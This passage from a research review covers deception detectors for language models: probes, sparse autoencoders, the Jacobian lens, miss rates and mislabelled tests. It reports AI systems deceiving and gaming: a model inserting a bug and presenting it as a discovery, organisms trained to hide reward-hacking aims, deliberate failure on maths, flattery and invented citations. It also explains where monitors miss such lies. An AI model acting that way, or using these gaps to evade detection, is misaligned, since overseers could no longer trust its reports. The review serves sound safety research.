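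Kumar also tested whether any principal component of the differences between deceptive and honest activations was larger than chance would produce, and found none. The test compared these differences with the same differences after randomly flipping their signs. As described, it could hardly have found a significant component, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. If every pair differs by about 2 along one direction, as we would expect from a deception direction, the differences barely vary around their average. Flipping half the signs spreads them between 2 and −2, so the randomized differences vary far more than the real ones. Kumar needed a significant component to test the cone hypothesis, and so left it undecided.

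Training a probe on one set and testing it on another gives better evidence about whether all deception shares a direction. Kumar predicted that if it did, the probe would reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on every other set.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Facts | Belief | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
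| Roleplay | Facts | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay | Belief | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief | Facts | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief | Roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

None of the 24 results reaches 0.90, and 11 are below chance. The probes trained on roleplay transferred best, but in the largest model even they failed on the belief set. Kumar checked whether the probes were using the wrong layer for the new set, and found that retraining them at the better layer did not help on average in the two larger models. The size of the effect is uncertain because the starting averages given for that check (0.711 and 0.602) don't match the averages of the table's last two columns (0.575 and 0.418).

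### A score worse than chance

In the 27B model, the probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.147 on the belief set, so it gave an honest reply a higher deception score than a deceptive one about 85% of the time. A researcher with labels for the belief set could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.853. An auditor who treats low scores as evidence that deception is absent has no such labels, and would not know to reverse them.

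Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of honest replies exceed it. An AUROC of 0.147 puts the deceptive curve about 1.5 standard deviations below the honest one, so only about one deceptive reply in 14,000 exceeds the threshold. She gets about 30 flags if all 3,000 of her transcripts are honest, but only about 15 if half are deceptive. Random flagging would be uninformative, but this probe is misleading, because it flags fewer transcripts the more often the model deceives. It also directs reviewers to the wrong transcripts, since the deceptive ones tend to rank lowest.

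An auditor can partly protect herself by treating too few flags as a warning. An honest model would produce 15 or fewer flags in only about one audit in 500. But this works only when deception is very common. If 30 of the 3,000 transcripts were deceptive, the expected number of flags would fall only from 30 to 29.7.

It is less clear what the failures reveal about deception itself. Kumar induced all the deception with prompts, and between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies in the facts set gave the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these replies as highly as the successful lies, so they had probably learned to recognise the instruction to lie. If so, their failure on another set may show that the instructions differed rather than that the model had a second way of deceiving. All the models also came from one family. Kumar planned a fourth set in which models would deliberately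 fail tests of ability, but dropped it because they rarely complied. Whatever the explanation for the failures, someone who took a probe's low score as evidence of honesty would still have missed the deception in the other set.

More varied training data helped with a related problem. When Kumar asked the 27B model to reply in various styles, such as that of a pirate or a Shakespearean character, the facts probe fell to an average AUROC of 0.485. A probe that also trained on four of the eight styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. Most of that difference came from reading a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921. With the layer held fixed, the extra styles raised the score from 0.921 to 0.983, and from 0.916 to 0.979 in the 4B model, removing about three quarters of the shortfall from a perfect score. This shows that a probe can learn to ignore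 unfamiliar wording, but not that it can recognise an unfamiliar kind of deception.

### Removing the best direction and looking again

A probe stops looking once it has found one good direction. Boxo and colleagues checked for others by removing that direction and training a new probe on what remained. They worked with six models of up to 14 billion parameters and the arguments that these had written for right and wrong answers. Removing a direction *w* means replacing every *h* with

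*h′* = *h* − (*w·h* / *w·w*) *w*

For the small probe used earlier, with *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *h* = (0.4, 0.1, 1.0), the fraction is 1.2 / 5.25, or about 0.23. Subtracting that much of *w* gives *h′* = (−0.06, 0.33, 0.89), and *w·h′* is zero. After the same procedure is applied to every reply, the old probe gives them all the same score. If a new probe can still separate deceptive replies from honest ones, it must be using something else. Iterative nullspace projection repeats this procedure until new probes do no better than chance.

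Boxo and colleagues found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two of the larger models. A single difference spread thinly over thousands of activations could produce that many directions, so the count does not establish that the larger models had nearly 100 ways of deceiving. A probe trained on limited data finds the direction of such a difference only approximately, so removing the direction it found leaves some of the signal for the next probe to detect. Arguments for wrong answers may also differ from arguments for right ones in vocabulary or confidence, and a probe can use each such difference to tell them apart.

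All of these clues came from the same set of prompted arguments. The experiment shows that a probe reading one direction misses much usable information. It doesn't show whether a model could deceive in a way that changed some of the directions without changing the one the probe reads. Testing this would require following the directions across different kinds of deception, as Kumar's transfer tests do for whole probes.

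### Gaps in the feature dictionary

A sparse autoencoder might contain a feature for a form of deception that nobody thought to train a probe on. Researchers usually look for such features by searching the labels. *The Secret Agenda* tried this with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. In most examples of a model lying about its role in a game, the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate, so an auditor who monitored only those four would have missed most of the lies. The only feature that activated reliably was labelled as relating to secrecy in interactions.

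The team then gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and, without relying on the labels, compared its feature activity when it made the trade with its activity when it refused. The two groups separated clearly. But in a parallel analysis with a smaller autoencoder, the features that differed most concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features could be distinguishing an order from a refusal and have no bearing on deception. The team calls its findings preliminary, and it tested some of the models in its game for as few as two rounds.

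In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) also selected features by comparing conditions. They asked two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true, with an instruction to answer truthfully, one to answer deceptively, or neither. Feature activity was similar under the truthful and neutral prompts but changed substantially under the deceptive one, mostly in the early and middle layers, and several features changed consistently. Searching labels is therefore an unreliable way to find out what a dictionary contains. But the deceptive prompt began by telling the model that it was a dishonest AI assistant, so these features may respond to being told to lie, as Kumar's probes seem to.

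Neither study measured how complete a dictionary is. An auditor could test this for a particular kind of lie. The autoencoder produces an imperfect copy *ĥ* of the activations *h*, leaving a remainder *e* = *h* − *ĥ*. If a probe trained on *e* can separate lies from honest replies, the dictionary lacks some information about those lies. If it can't, but a probe trained on the features can, the dictionary is probably adequate for them. The result would not extend to other kinds of lies, which might depend on a part of *e* that was irrelevant to the lies tested.

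### If deception had to pass through one place

Adding forms to a list never shows that the list is complete. An auditor could avoid the problem if every deception of the relevant kind, however it began, had to use some representation *R*. The argument would then be short:

1. If the model is deceiving someone in this way, *R* is present.
2. *R* is absent.
3. So the model is not deceiving anyone in this way.

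The logic is sound, and the first premise makes the claim of absence more testable because the premise can be refuted on its own. A researcher can look for a confirmed deception during which *R* was absent, or block *R* and see whether the deception continues. If many such attempts failed to refute the premise, it would deserve some trust. The written plans that Smith and colleagues describe are a candidate for *R*, at least for complicated deceptions.

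A premise that is only mostly true still has some value. If 80% of a model's deceptions use *R*, and a detector detects *R* in 95% of the cases where it is present, it catches at least 76% of the deceptions. A perfect detector of *R* would catch only 80%, because the other deceptions don't use *R*.

A promising candidate for *R* appeared in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied information a model is ready to put into words. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes this as information the model doesn't output but could if asked. A deceiver has to keep track of something it isn't saying, so one might expect to find its intentions there.

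They find such information with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Imagine changing the activations *h* slightly at one layer and one token, and recording how the final layer changes at that token and the tokens after it. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. The researchers averaged it over many positions in a thousand prompts to get a table *J* for each layer. Multiplying *h* by *J*, and then by the table *W* that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

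lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here "norm" is a rescaling step and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that *h* inclines the model to say, now or later, in an average context. Each word corresponds to a direction in the activations. Combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, make up what the researchers call the J-space.

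Some reasoning does seem to depend on the J-space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 90 problems of this kind, the team split the model's representation of the unspoken step into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept produced the answer for that concept 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time, and 6% of the time when the team prevented the change from re-entering the J-space. For this sort of reasoning, the premise that the representation is necessary is close to true.

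In other tasks, the lens can miss information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue passages with line breaks at a regular width. It broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains, but numbers were essentially missing from the lens. Changing numbers in the J-space made no difference to the line breaks. When the team asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space, and changing them changed the answer. The model had therefore used the line length to place its line breaks without putting it in the J-space.

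An experiment with language gave a similar result. After the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Anthropic's companion article, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the difference to that between planning where to go shopping and keeping one's balance. A chatbot that works out what a customer would do if she knew the real date is doing something like planning, while one that has learned to name early dates may be doing something more like breaking lines. The researchers do not claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through the J-space, and they suggest that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass it. They also cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space, so an auditor can't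 assume that a particular deception does.

Their audits show how useful the lens can be when deception does appear in it. Claude Opus 4.6 once failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens as the model began the edit, before it had written anything related to deception. The team also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on questions such as 17 times 23, but never for a version without the hidden aim. Neither word appeared in the logit lens, an older tool that leaves out the correction *J*.

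In these examples, the signal was present. To argue from its absence, an auditor needs to know how often a model deceives while the signal is missing, and successful detections don't measure that. One model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks illustrates the problem. The lens showed words such as "trick" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests, but nothing unusual on other requests. Gurnee and colleagues consider this consistent with a fault confined to coding. An auditor who had tested the model only on non-coding requests would have found no sign of it.

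The lens also has limits as a detector of what passes through the J-space. It can identify only concepts that have a single token of their own, so an auditor searching for any other concept might find nothing even when it was present. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and at some positions nobody can interpret them. It also lists words without showing how they relate. In a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive, "fake" appeared because the model suspected that the situation was artificial. The model did not blackmail him in any of the 180 runs, so an auditor searching for "fake" would have flagged a model that was behaving well.

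The J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations, yet it had most of the influence on what the model reported and how it solved the spider problem. An autoencoder that reproduced 90% of the variation could in principle have missed the J-space entirely. A small remainder *e* therefore does not prove that a feature dictionary is complete enough for detecting deception, and it is better to test the remainder directly.

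### Searching for what was missed, and when to stop

The delivery auditor has one probe, trained on instructed lies. She can begin by removing its direction and training another probe on the same examples, as Boxo and colleagues did. She should score each new probe on examples it did not train on, using enough of them to detect a weak signal. With 400 examples, half of them deceptive, a probe that has learned nothing will score between 45% and 55% in about 95% of tests, so a score of 52% could mean that no signal remains or that a weak one does.

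Linear probes can all perform at chance while a signal remains. Suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in lies and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in honest replies. Both groups average (0, 0), and no weighted sum puts all the lies on one side of a threshold and all the honest replies on the other. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every lie and −1 for every honest reply, which a small neural network can learn. Kumar tried such a network and found no notable gain, but the linear probes were already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement. Training the network after removing all the directions that linear probes can find would be more informative. Because a larger network can also memorise its examples, the auditor should train it again with the labels shuffled and check that its advantage on new examples disappears.

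Both methods find only forms of deception that occur in the examples. To find other forms, she needs examples of lies that the chatbot tells to keep an order, misleading omissions, and the trained habit of naming early dates. She can train a probe on all but one of these kinds and test it on the one she left out. If the probe fails, that kind needs its own detector, and she can add it to the training set and leave out another. For anything that resembles the lookup table or the chess program, she should also compare a sample of the chatbot's replies with the shop's records, regardless of the probes' results. Training a model against a detector can change the form its deception takes, so she should repeat the search on any model trained this way.

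Each added detector can raise more false alarms. If 100 detectors each flag 1% of honest transcripts, and their errors are unrelated, together they flag 63% of them. To keep the total at 1%, each detector could flag only about one honest transcript in 10,000, and a threshold that strict would miss more deception. Watching for every conceivable form could therefore make the likely ones harder to catch. It makes sense to start with the forms that the model's training could plausibly have produced and those that would do the most harm.

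The auditor should decide when to stop before she starts. A reasonable rule is to stop only once all three of these conditions hold: new linear probes perform within a stated margin of chance, larger networks improve on them by less than a stated amount, and a kind of deception chosen by somebody else lowers the detector's score by no more than a limit she set in advance. She should then name the forms she tested in her claim. Another auditor could challenge a claim such as "No sign of knowingly false delivery dates, whether instructed or habitual" by producing an example. Her evidence will still be limited by the forms of deception she didn't think of.

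## Measuring how often a detector misses deception

The auditor of the delivery chatbot has a list of forms its deception might take, but she doesn't know how much of each form her probe would miss. She can't find out from her 3,000 transcripts, because nobody knows whether they contain lies that the probe missed. She has to run the probe on other transcripts she already knows are deceptive and count how many it flags. If it flags hardly any, her negative finding is very weak evidence against deception, since she would have got about 30 flags whether or not the chatbot was lying.

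### Building a test from known lies

The tester can get known lies by instructing the chatbot to lie, pressuring it to keep orders, or training a copy of it to lie. For each transcript, she then has to check that the chatbot believed the opposite of what it said. Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence for a model's beliefs into what the model says or does elsewhere, what its internals show, and how it acquired the belief. They recommend avoiding lies that could be reflexes and checking that the belief persists across several contexts. The check itself must not create the belief. Starting the model's answer with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but supplying part of the answer might change what the model believes.

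Next, she settles everything that affects the score before anyone runs the probe on the test lies, including the layer, the way she averages over tokens, any follow-up question and the threshold. For their test of instructed lies, Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 3,000 samples made with 20 prompts and tested them on about 5,000 samples made with 128 other prompts. The two sets shared no trivia questions. Half of the prompts that induced lying also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged, which makes the test harder for detectors that ask a follow-up question.

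A miss rate needs a margin of error. If the probe misses 80 of 200 lies, the miss rate is 40%, and chance alone could have moved it by about 7 percentage points either way. That margin assumes 200 separate lies. If the chatbot instead told 20 lies ten times each, and the probe gives the same result for every repetition of a lie, the margin is about 21 points. Hollinsworth and colleagues allow for this by treating all the answers to one question as a block when they calculate their margins.

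An auditor should measure the miss rate on the model she is auditing. Cooney and colleagues applied Goldowsky-Dill's method to many models, training a new probe for each, and balanced accuracy on instructed lies ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. If each probe flagged 1% of honest replies, the miss rate would range from 71% down to 9%. Balanced accuracy differed even between the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B (0.95) and Qwen 3.6 27B (0.84), whose probes would miss 9% and 31% of the lies.

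Finally, the evaluator repeats the test on kinds of deception the probe was not trained on. Most of the disagreement among published results comes from this step, but the choice of threshold can also change a result a lot.

### A threshold set from the wrong scores

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill's group reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could match that result only by copying an error in the released code, which set the threshold from single tokens. Correcting the error raised the miss rate on one roleplaying dataset from 4% to almost 27%, even though the probe and the replies stayed the same. Cooney's group measured this with their own version of the probe on that dataset alone, so it doesn't show how much the other results would worsen.

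The direction of the change is surprising, because averaging smooths out extreme scores. A threshold set from single tokens should therefore be too strict for averages and make the probe look worse. Very short replies may explain the result, since the average score of a one-word reply can be as extreme as a single token's score. Such a reply counts as much as any other when the threshold comes from whole replies, but it is one token among many thousands when the threshold comes from pooled tokens. An auditor whose chatbot often answers "Yes" or "9 May" should check how the probe scores short honest replies.

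Cooney and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill's group had itself warned that thresholds were unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly affect the share of lies caught.

### Lies that models were trained to tell

Lies that a model is told to tell are easy to collect, but people worry more about a model that has acquired a hidden aim in training. Researchers can test detectors on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The team therefore trained 13 of its own, covering seven behaviours on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each.

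One organism assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine form, *allée*. When asked directly for the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing it, and then does so. Other organisms invent academic citations, flatter users who seem to work at Anthropic, or deliberately fail maths questions in English.

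To make each organism, the team wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt. Another model made small corrections to the answers. The team then trained the original model on the corrected answers without the prompt, so that it would show the behaviour unprompted.

To check that the models held the hidden beliefs, the team kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. But they had trained the models on such reasoning, so it might have been imitation that didn't influence the answers. They therefore also tested some of the organisms on new kinds of question where the belief would matter but wasn't mentioned. The gender organisms used their belief in 60% of these cases on one Qwen model and 78% on the other. The organisms that fail maths questions reasoned about doing so on 94% of the new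 maths questions. Even a model that held the belief firmly wouldn't reach 100%, since it could answer many of the questions without using it.

The team compared three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. One was Goldowsky-Dill's probe. Another was the probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?". The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and uses log-probabilities, which measure how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" on each. The medians were:

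| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

At the intended 1% false positive rate, these detectors caught about 5%, 31% and 1% of the trained lies. An auditor who measured a miss rate of about 30% on instructed lies and assumed it applied to trained ones would have greatly underestimated how many trained lies the detectors missed.

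Unlike the instructed lies, the trained lies were learned in training and were about the models themselves instead of trivia. To separate the effects of these two differences, the team gave the gender prompts to a Qwen model without that training. Goldowsky-Dill's probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline on the trained lies.

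A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score is partly an artefact, because they selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They also note that their organisms learned from prompted answers and so probably resemble prompted models in some ways. Lies that arise at another stage of training might be easier or harder to detect.

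### Hidden goals and elicited beliefs

Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results a few months later. They trained probes on their own large collection of transcripts and tested them on eight organisms, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Seven came from Cooney's group, and Hollinsworth's team trained the eighth, called bird-labs, to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company and to deny doing so.

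The team asked each organism about the goal it had and about goals it did not have. It typically denied them all, so its denial of the real goal was a lie and its other denials were honest. They removed the written reasoning from the transcript, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the result with their most flexible probe, the small neural network that reads six layers at once. The table below also gives the share of lies the probe caught when its threshold was set to flag at most 2% of the organism's honest denials.

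| Organism's hidden behaviour | Number of lies | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes bird-labs | 255 | 0.997 | 94% |
| Avoids harm to animals | 153 | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 306 | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 108 | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 261 | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes user is male | 456 | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes user is female | 621 | 0.81 | 48% |
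| Fails maths in English | 282 | 0.63 | 5% |

The 0.997 AUROC that the paper highlights is for the organism the team built itself. On the seven from Cooney's group, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94. Across all eight, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies, so it missed about 60% on a typical organism. An auditor could not have inferred this miss rate from the AUROC. The probe's AUROC was higher on the self-promoting organism than on the one that assumes the user is female, but the share of lies it caught was only about a third as large.

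The team also measured how strongly each organism leaned towards saying that it had or had not answered truthfully. This self-report had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's. The organisms were therefore not hiding their lies very thoroughly, so the probe's results are little evidence of how well it would work on a model that denies lying as confidently as it says it told the truth.

In another test, the team established what a model believed by asking it a multiple-choice question ten times and keeping the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then told the model that the answer key marked a different option as correct. The model often argued for that option without mentioning the key. The team then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key and filled in "Yes" as the model's reply, which was false in these cases.

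The follow-up question matters because the new answer alone might be sincere, since a model could reasonably change its mind on learning what the answer key says. But if the model claims it would have answered the same way without the key, it contradicts the answers it gave all ten times it didn't have the key. That claim is a knowing falsehood only if the model can tell that the key influenced it, which seems likely in many of these cases because its reasoning usually mentioned the key.

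The team set the threshold in advance, using held-out honest transcripts from their collection. On all but the two smallest models, the flexible probe caught between 53% and 97% of the false claims and flagged at most 7% of the true ones. A simpler linear version, with the reasoning removed, caught at most 42% of the false claims on any model. So a probe can miss most of the lies in a set even when another probe trained on the same examples catches most of them.

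### Why the two studies differ

In an appendix, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare their probe with the "did you lie?" probe on the seven shared organisms. They give a median AUROC of 0.94 for theirs and 0.75 for the other. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, mostly written by other models |
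| Probe | One layer, one token | Six layers, all tokens of the last exchange |
| Where it reads | The answer to "did you lie?" | The denial itself |
| Questions about the hidden behaviour | 40 to 78 per organism | 51 to 99 per organism |
| Honest comparison | Other questions, such as whether it knows the user's age | Denials of goals that the organism does not have |
| Organisms | Built on both Qwen models | Built on Qwen 3.6 only |

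Both studies kept only lies in which the written reasoning showed the hidden goal, so how the lies were selected probably explains little of the difference. The source of the questions also mattered little, since the newer probe did about equally well on questions released with the organisms and on new ones.

The probe's design mattered more. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used their training data but read a single layer with a linear probe, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across layers. The design therefore accounts for roughly half the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. They have not separated the effects of the remaining differences, such as the training data and the honest comparisons.

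Their probe also had access to the organism's written reasoning in this comparison. The team had kept only lies whose reasoning stated the goal, so some of the probe's signal may have come from that text. Without the reasoning, the median for the same seven organisms is 0.90, still well above 0.75.

The gap between the two probes is much smaller when each uses a threshold to flag lies. In the test without the reasoning, the newer probe caught a median of 37% of lies across the seven shared organisms while flagging at most 2% of honest denials. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe. The newer probe also had an advantage, because its threshold came from each organism's own honest denials, while Cooney's group set theirs on ordinary instructions, as an auditor might have to. The newer probe ranks lies above honest denials more reliably,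 but an auditor who can tolerate few false flags would still miss most lies with either probe.

A miss can be hard to interpret. The newer probe caught only 5% of the lies told by the organism that fails maths questions, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it without any lead-up, in which case there was no lie to catch. As a second check, they used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it also caught only 6%.

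They tested the suggestion by having the organism answer a maths question wrongly just before they asked about its goal. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, as it would if the wrong answer had reminded the organism of its goal. But the wrong answer also put evidence of the goal into the transcript, and the probe had been trained on falsehoods that contradict something in the transcript, so the lie may simply have been easier to detect. AUROC rose for all eight organisms, including those that had given no reason to doubt their beliefs. An auditor can use the method either way. For example, after the delivery chatbot gives a customer a date, she could immediately ask it whether it shades its dates.

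### Kinds of lie that the training left out

In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of tests covering different reasons for lying and different things to lie about. The detectors they tried did little better than chance in many of its settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) examined whether using a different layer or a more flexible probe would improve detection.

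They used four of its settings. In one, the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. In another, the model denies knowing the user's gender. In the other two, a truthful answer could help someone cause harm, so the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in one and denies knowing how to do something dangerous in the other. The results below are for an ordinary logistic regression probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The early layer is a fifth of the way through the model and the later layer is two thirds.

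| Kind of lie | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, later layer | Lies caught, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 99% |
| Denies knowing user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 10% |
| Wrong answer to avoid harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denies dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0% |

The probe caught nearly every lie of one kind and no lies of another. Moving to a later layer improved the ranking of lies about gender but made the ranking of wrong answers worse than chance, so no single layer was best. More flexible probes helped only sometimes, and sparse autoencoder features did about as well as the activations themselves.

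The impressive figures in the last column are less useful than they look, because the team flagged anything to which the probe gave a probability above 0.5, without setting a false positive rate. One can work out a minimum for that rate. Every lie that the probe flags has a higher score than every honest reply that it doesn't flag. If it flags a share *t* of the lies and a share *f* of the honest replies, then

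AUROC ≥ *t*(1 − *f*), and so *f* ≥ 1 − AUROC/*t*

For the false claims about itself, *f* is at least 1 − 0.84/0.99, or about 15%. For the wrong answers, it is at least 1 − 0.31/0.76, or about 59%. In the second case the detector catches about three quarters of the lies, but it also flags more than half of the honest replies, so it can't support a negative finding.

Moustafa and colleagues also trained new probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. At the later layer, these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on three of the settings and 0.82 on the wrong answers. The activations therefore contained information that could separate lies from honest replies, but a probe trained on other lies didn't use it correctly. The new probes may have relied partly on differences unrelated to lying, such as the topics of the questions, so their scores may overstate how well they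 detect lies.

### False alarms

A detector that flags everything misses nothing, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. False positives also tend to increase misses, because an auditor who gets too many will raise the threshold.

In the answer-key test, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of honest transcripts in their own collection. At that threshold, the more flexible probes flagged 20% to 97% of the true claims on the two smallest models. On questions about Chinese politics, three of their four probes also flagged most of the smallest model's honest answers. The larger models didn't have this problem, but an auditor would not have known that in advance.

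Changes in style can do similar damage. Kumar's probe fell to chance on replies in unfamiliar styles. A probe at chance that catches 60% of lies can be expected to flag about 60% of honest replies too.

Asking the model directly produces false alarms too. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues reported that Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many existing model organisms, confessed to behaviours it didn't have. They asked it 40 questions about each of four behaviours, such as inventing citations, and it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs. In another set of 22 questions, the ordinary Llama model also claimed to have a hidden objective. These errors also affect any detector that relies on such answers and any test that uses them as labels.

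One remedy is to score each transcript twice, with "Yes" and with "No" filled in as the answer to the follow-up question, and subtract one score from the other. This removes the effect of anything about the transcript, such as its length or style, that raises both scores equally, but not a bias that affects only one of the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues use this difference in most of their tests.

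### Cases that only look like deception

The miss rate is only as accurate as the labels on the test transcripts. Smith and colleagues describe three things that can be mistaken for deception: a reflex, a performance, and a sincere belief created by the prompt.

They illustrate reflexes with animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. One clue is whether the dog stops when the owner is clearly sceptical. The auditor can test her chatbot in a similar way. If it says 2 May as often to customers who have just looked up the true date as to everyone else, it probably has a habit. If it gives the false date only when a customer would believe it, a habit is less likely.

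When a test gives the model a role to play, its false statements may be acting rather than deception. In one MASK benchmark example, the model is a secret service agent who must answer the President's question about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and professional calm, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They think it is unclear whether a model in this position is trying to deceive anyone.

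A prompt can also change what the model believes. The same team told Gemini it was Qwen, another company's model. If Gemini still believed it was Gemini, saying "I am Qwen" would be a lie. Telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always ended the performances in MASK, but it rarely made Gemini give up this claim. The team concludes that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, so its answer was honest.

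These mistakes can push the measured miss rate in either direction. If a third of the "lies" in a test are sincere statements, a detector that catches 80% of real lies and flags 1% of sincere statements will seem to catch only about 54% of lies. If half of the lies are performances and half are real attempts to deceive, a detector that catches 90% of the performances and 20% of the real attempts will seem to catch 55%. An auditor who sees a figure of about 55% can't tell whether her detector's true catch rate is higher or lower.

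Wrong labels are a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Cooney and colleagues used a model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions to check the answers marked as correct in the part of Liars' Bench that contains wrong answers given to avoid harm. For Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers, though the checking model can also be wrong. The team is unsure how much the disputed labels affect published results.

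Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around these problems. Researchers could target statements that a model knows are false, which avoids having to prove that it intends to deceive, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could train a belief into the model, but would then have to check whether the training worked. Agents provide better evidence, since a model may act on one belief while asserting another. But real behaviour has many possible explanations, and existing models may rarely deceive strategically without being set up to do so.

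### Lies that nobody can verify

Even a test with perfect labels would be circular in how it verifies beliefs, because it can contain only lies that some method has already exposed.

The effect on the miss rate is easy to write down. Let *v* be the share of a model's lies that researchers can verify, *m*ᵥ the detector's miss rate on those, and *m*ᵤ its miss rate on the rest. Then the true miss rate is

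*m* = *v m*ᵥ + (1 − *v*) *m*ᵤ

If *v* is 0.7 and the test gives an *m*ᵥ of 20%, the true miss rate could be from 14% to 44%, because the test doesn't measure *m*ᵤ. Nobody knows *v* either. The upper end is more worrying because a lie that leaves no trace in a model's reasoning or in its behaviour elsewhere may also leave less for a probe to find. Cooney and colleagues suggest that making a lie detectable by one method could make it easier for other methods to detect, and call for research into how strong this effect is.

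Published tests discard many of the harder cases. Both studies of the seven organisms kept only lies that were visible in the written reasoning. For the questions about Chinese politics, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that a judge model scored as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. Clear labels allow a cleaner comparison of detectors, but the resulting miss rate applies only to clear cases.

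Another problem with taking labels from written reasoning is that, as Smith and colleagues explain, a deception the model never writes about would be labelled honest. A detector that responded only to written plans would get a perfect score on such a test, while one that caught the unwritten deception would be marked down for a false alarm.

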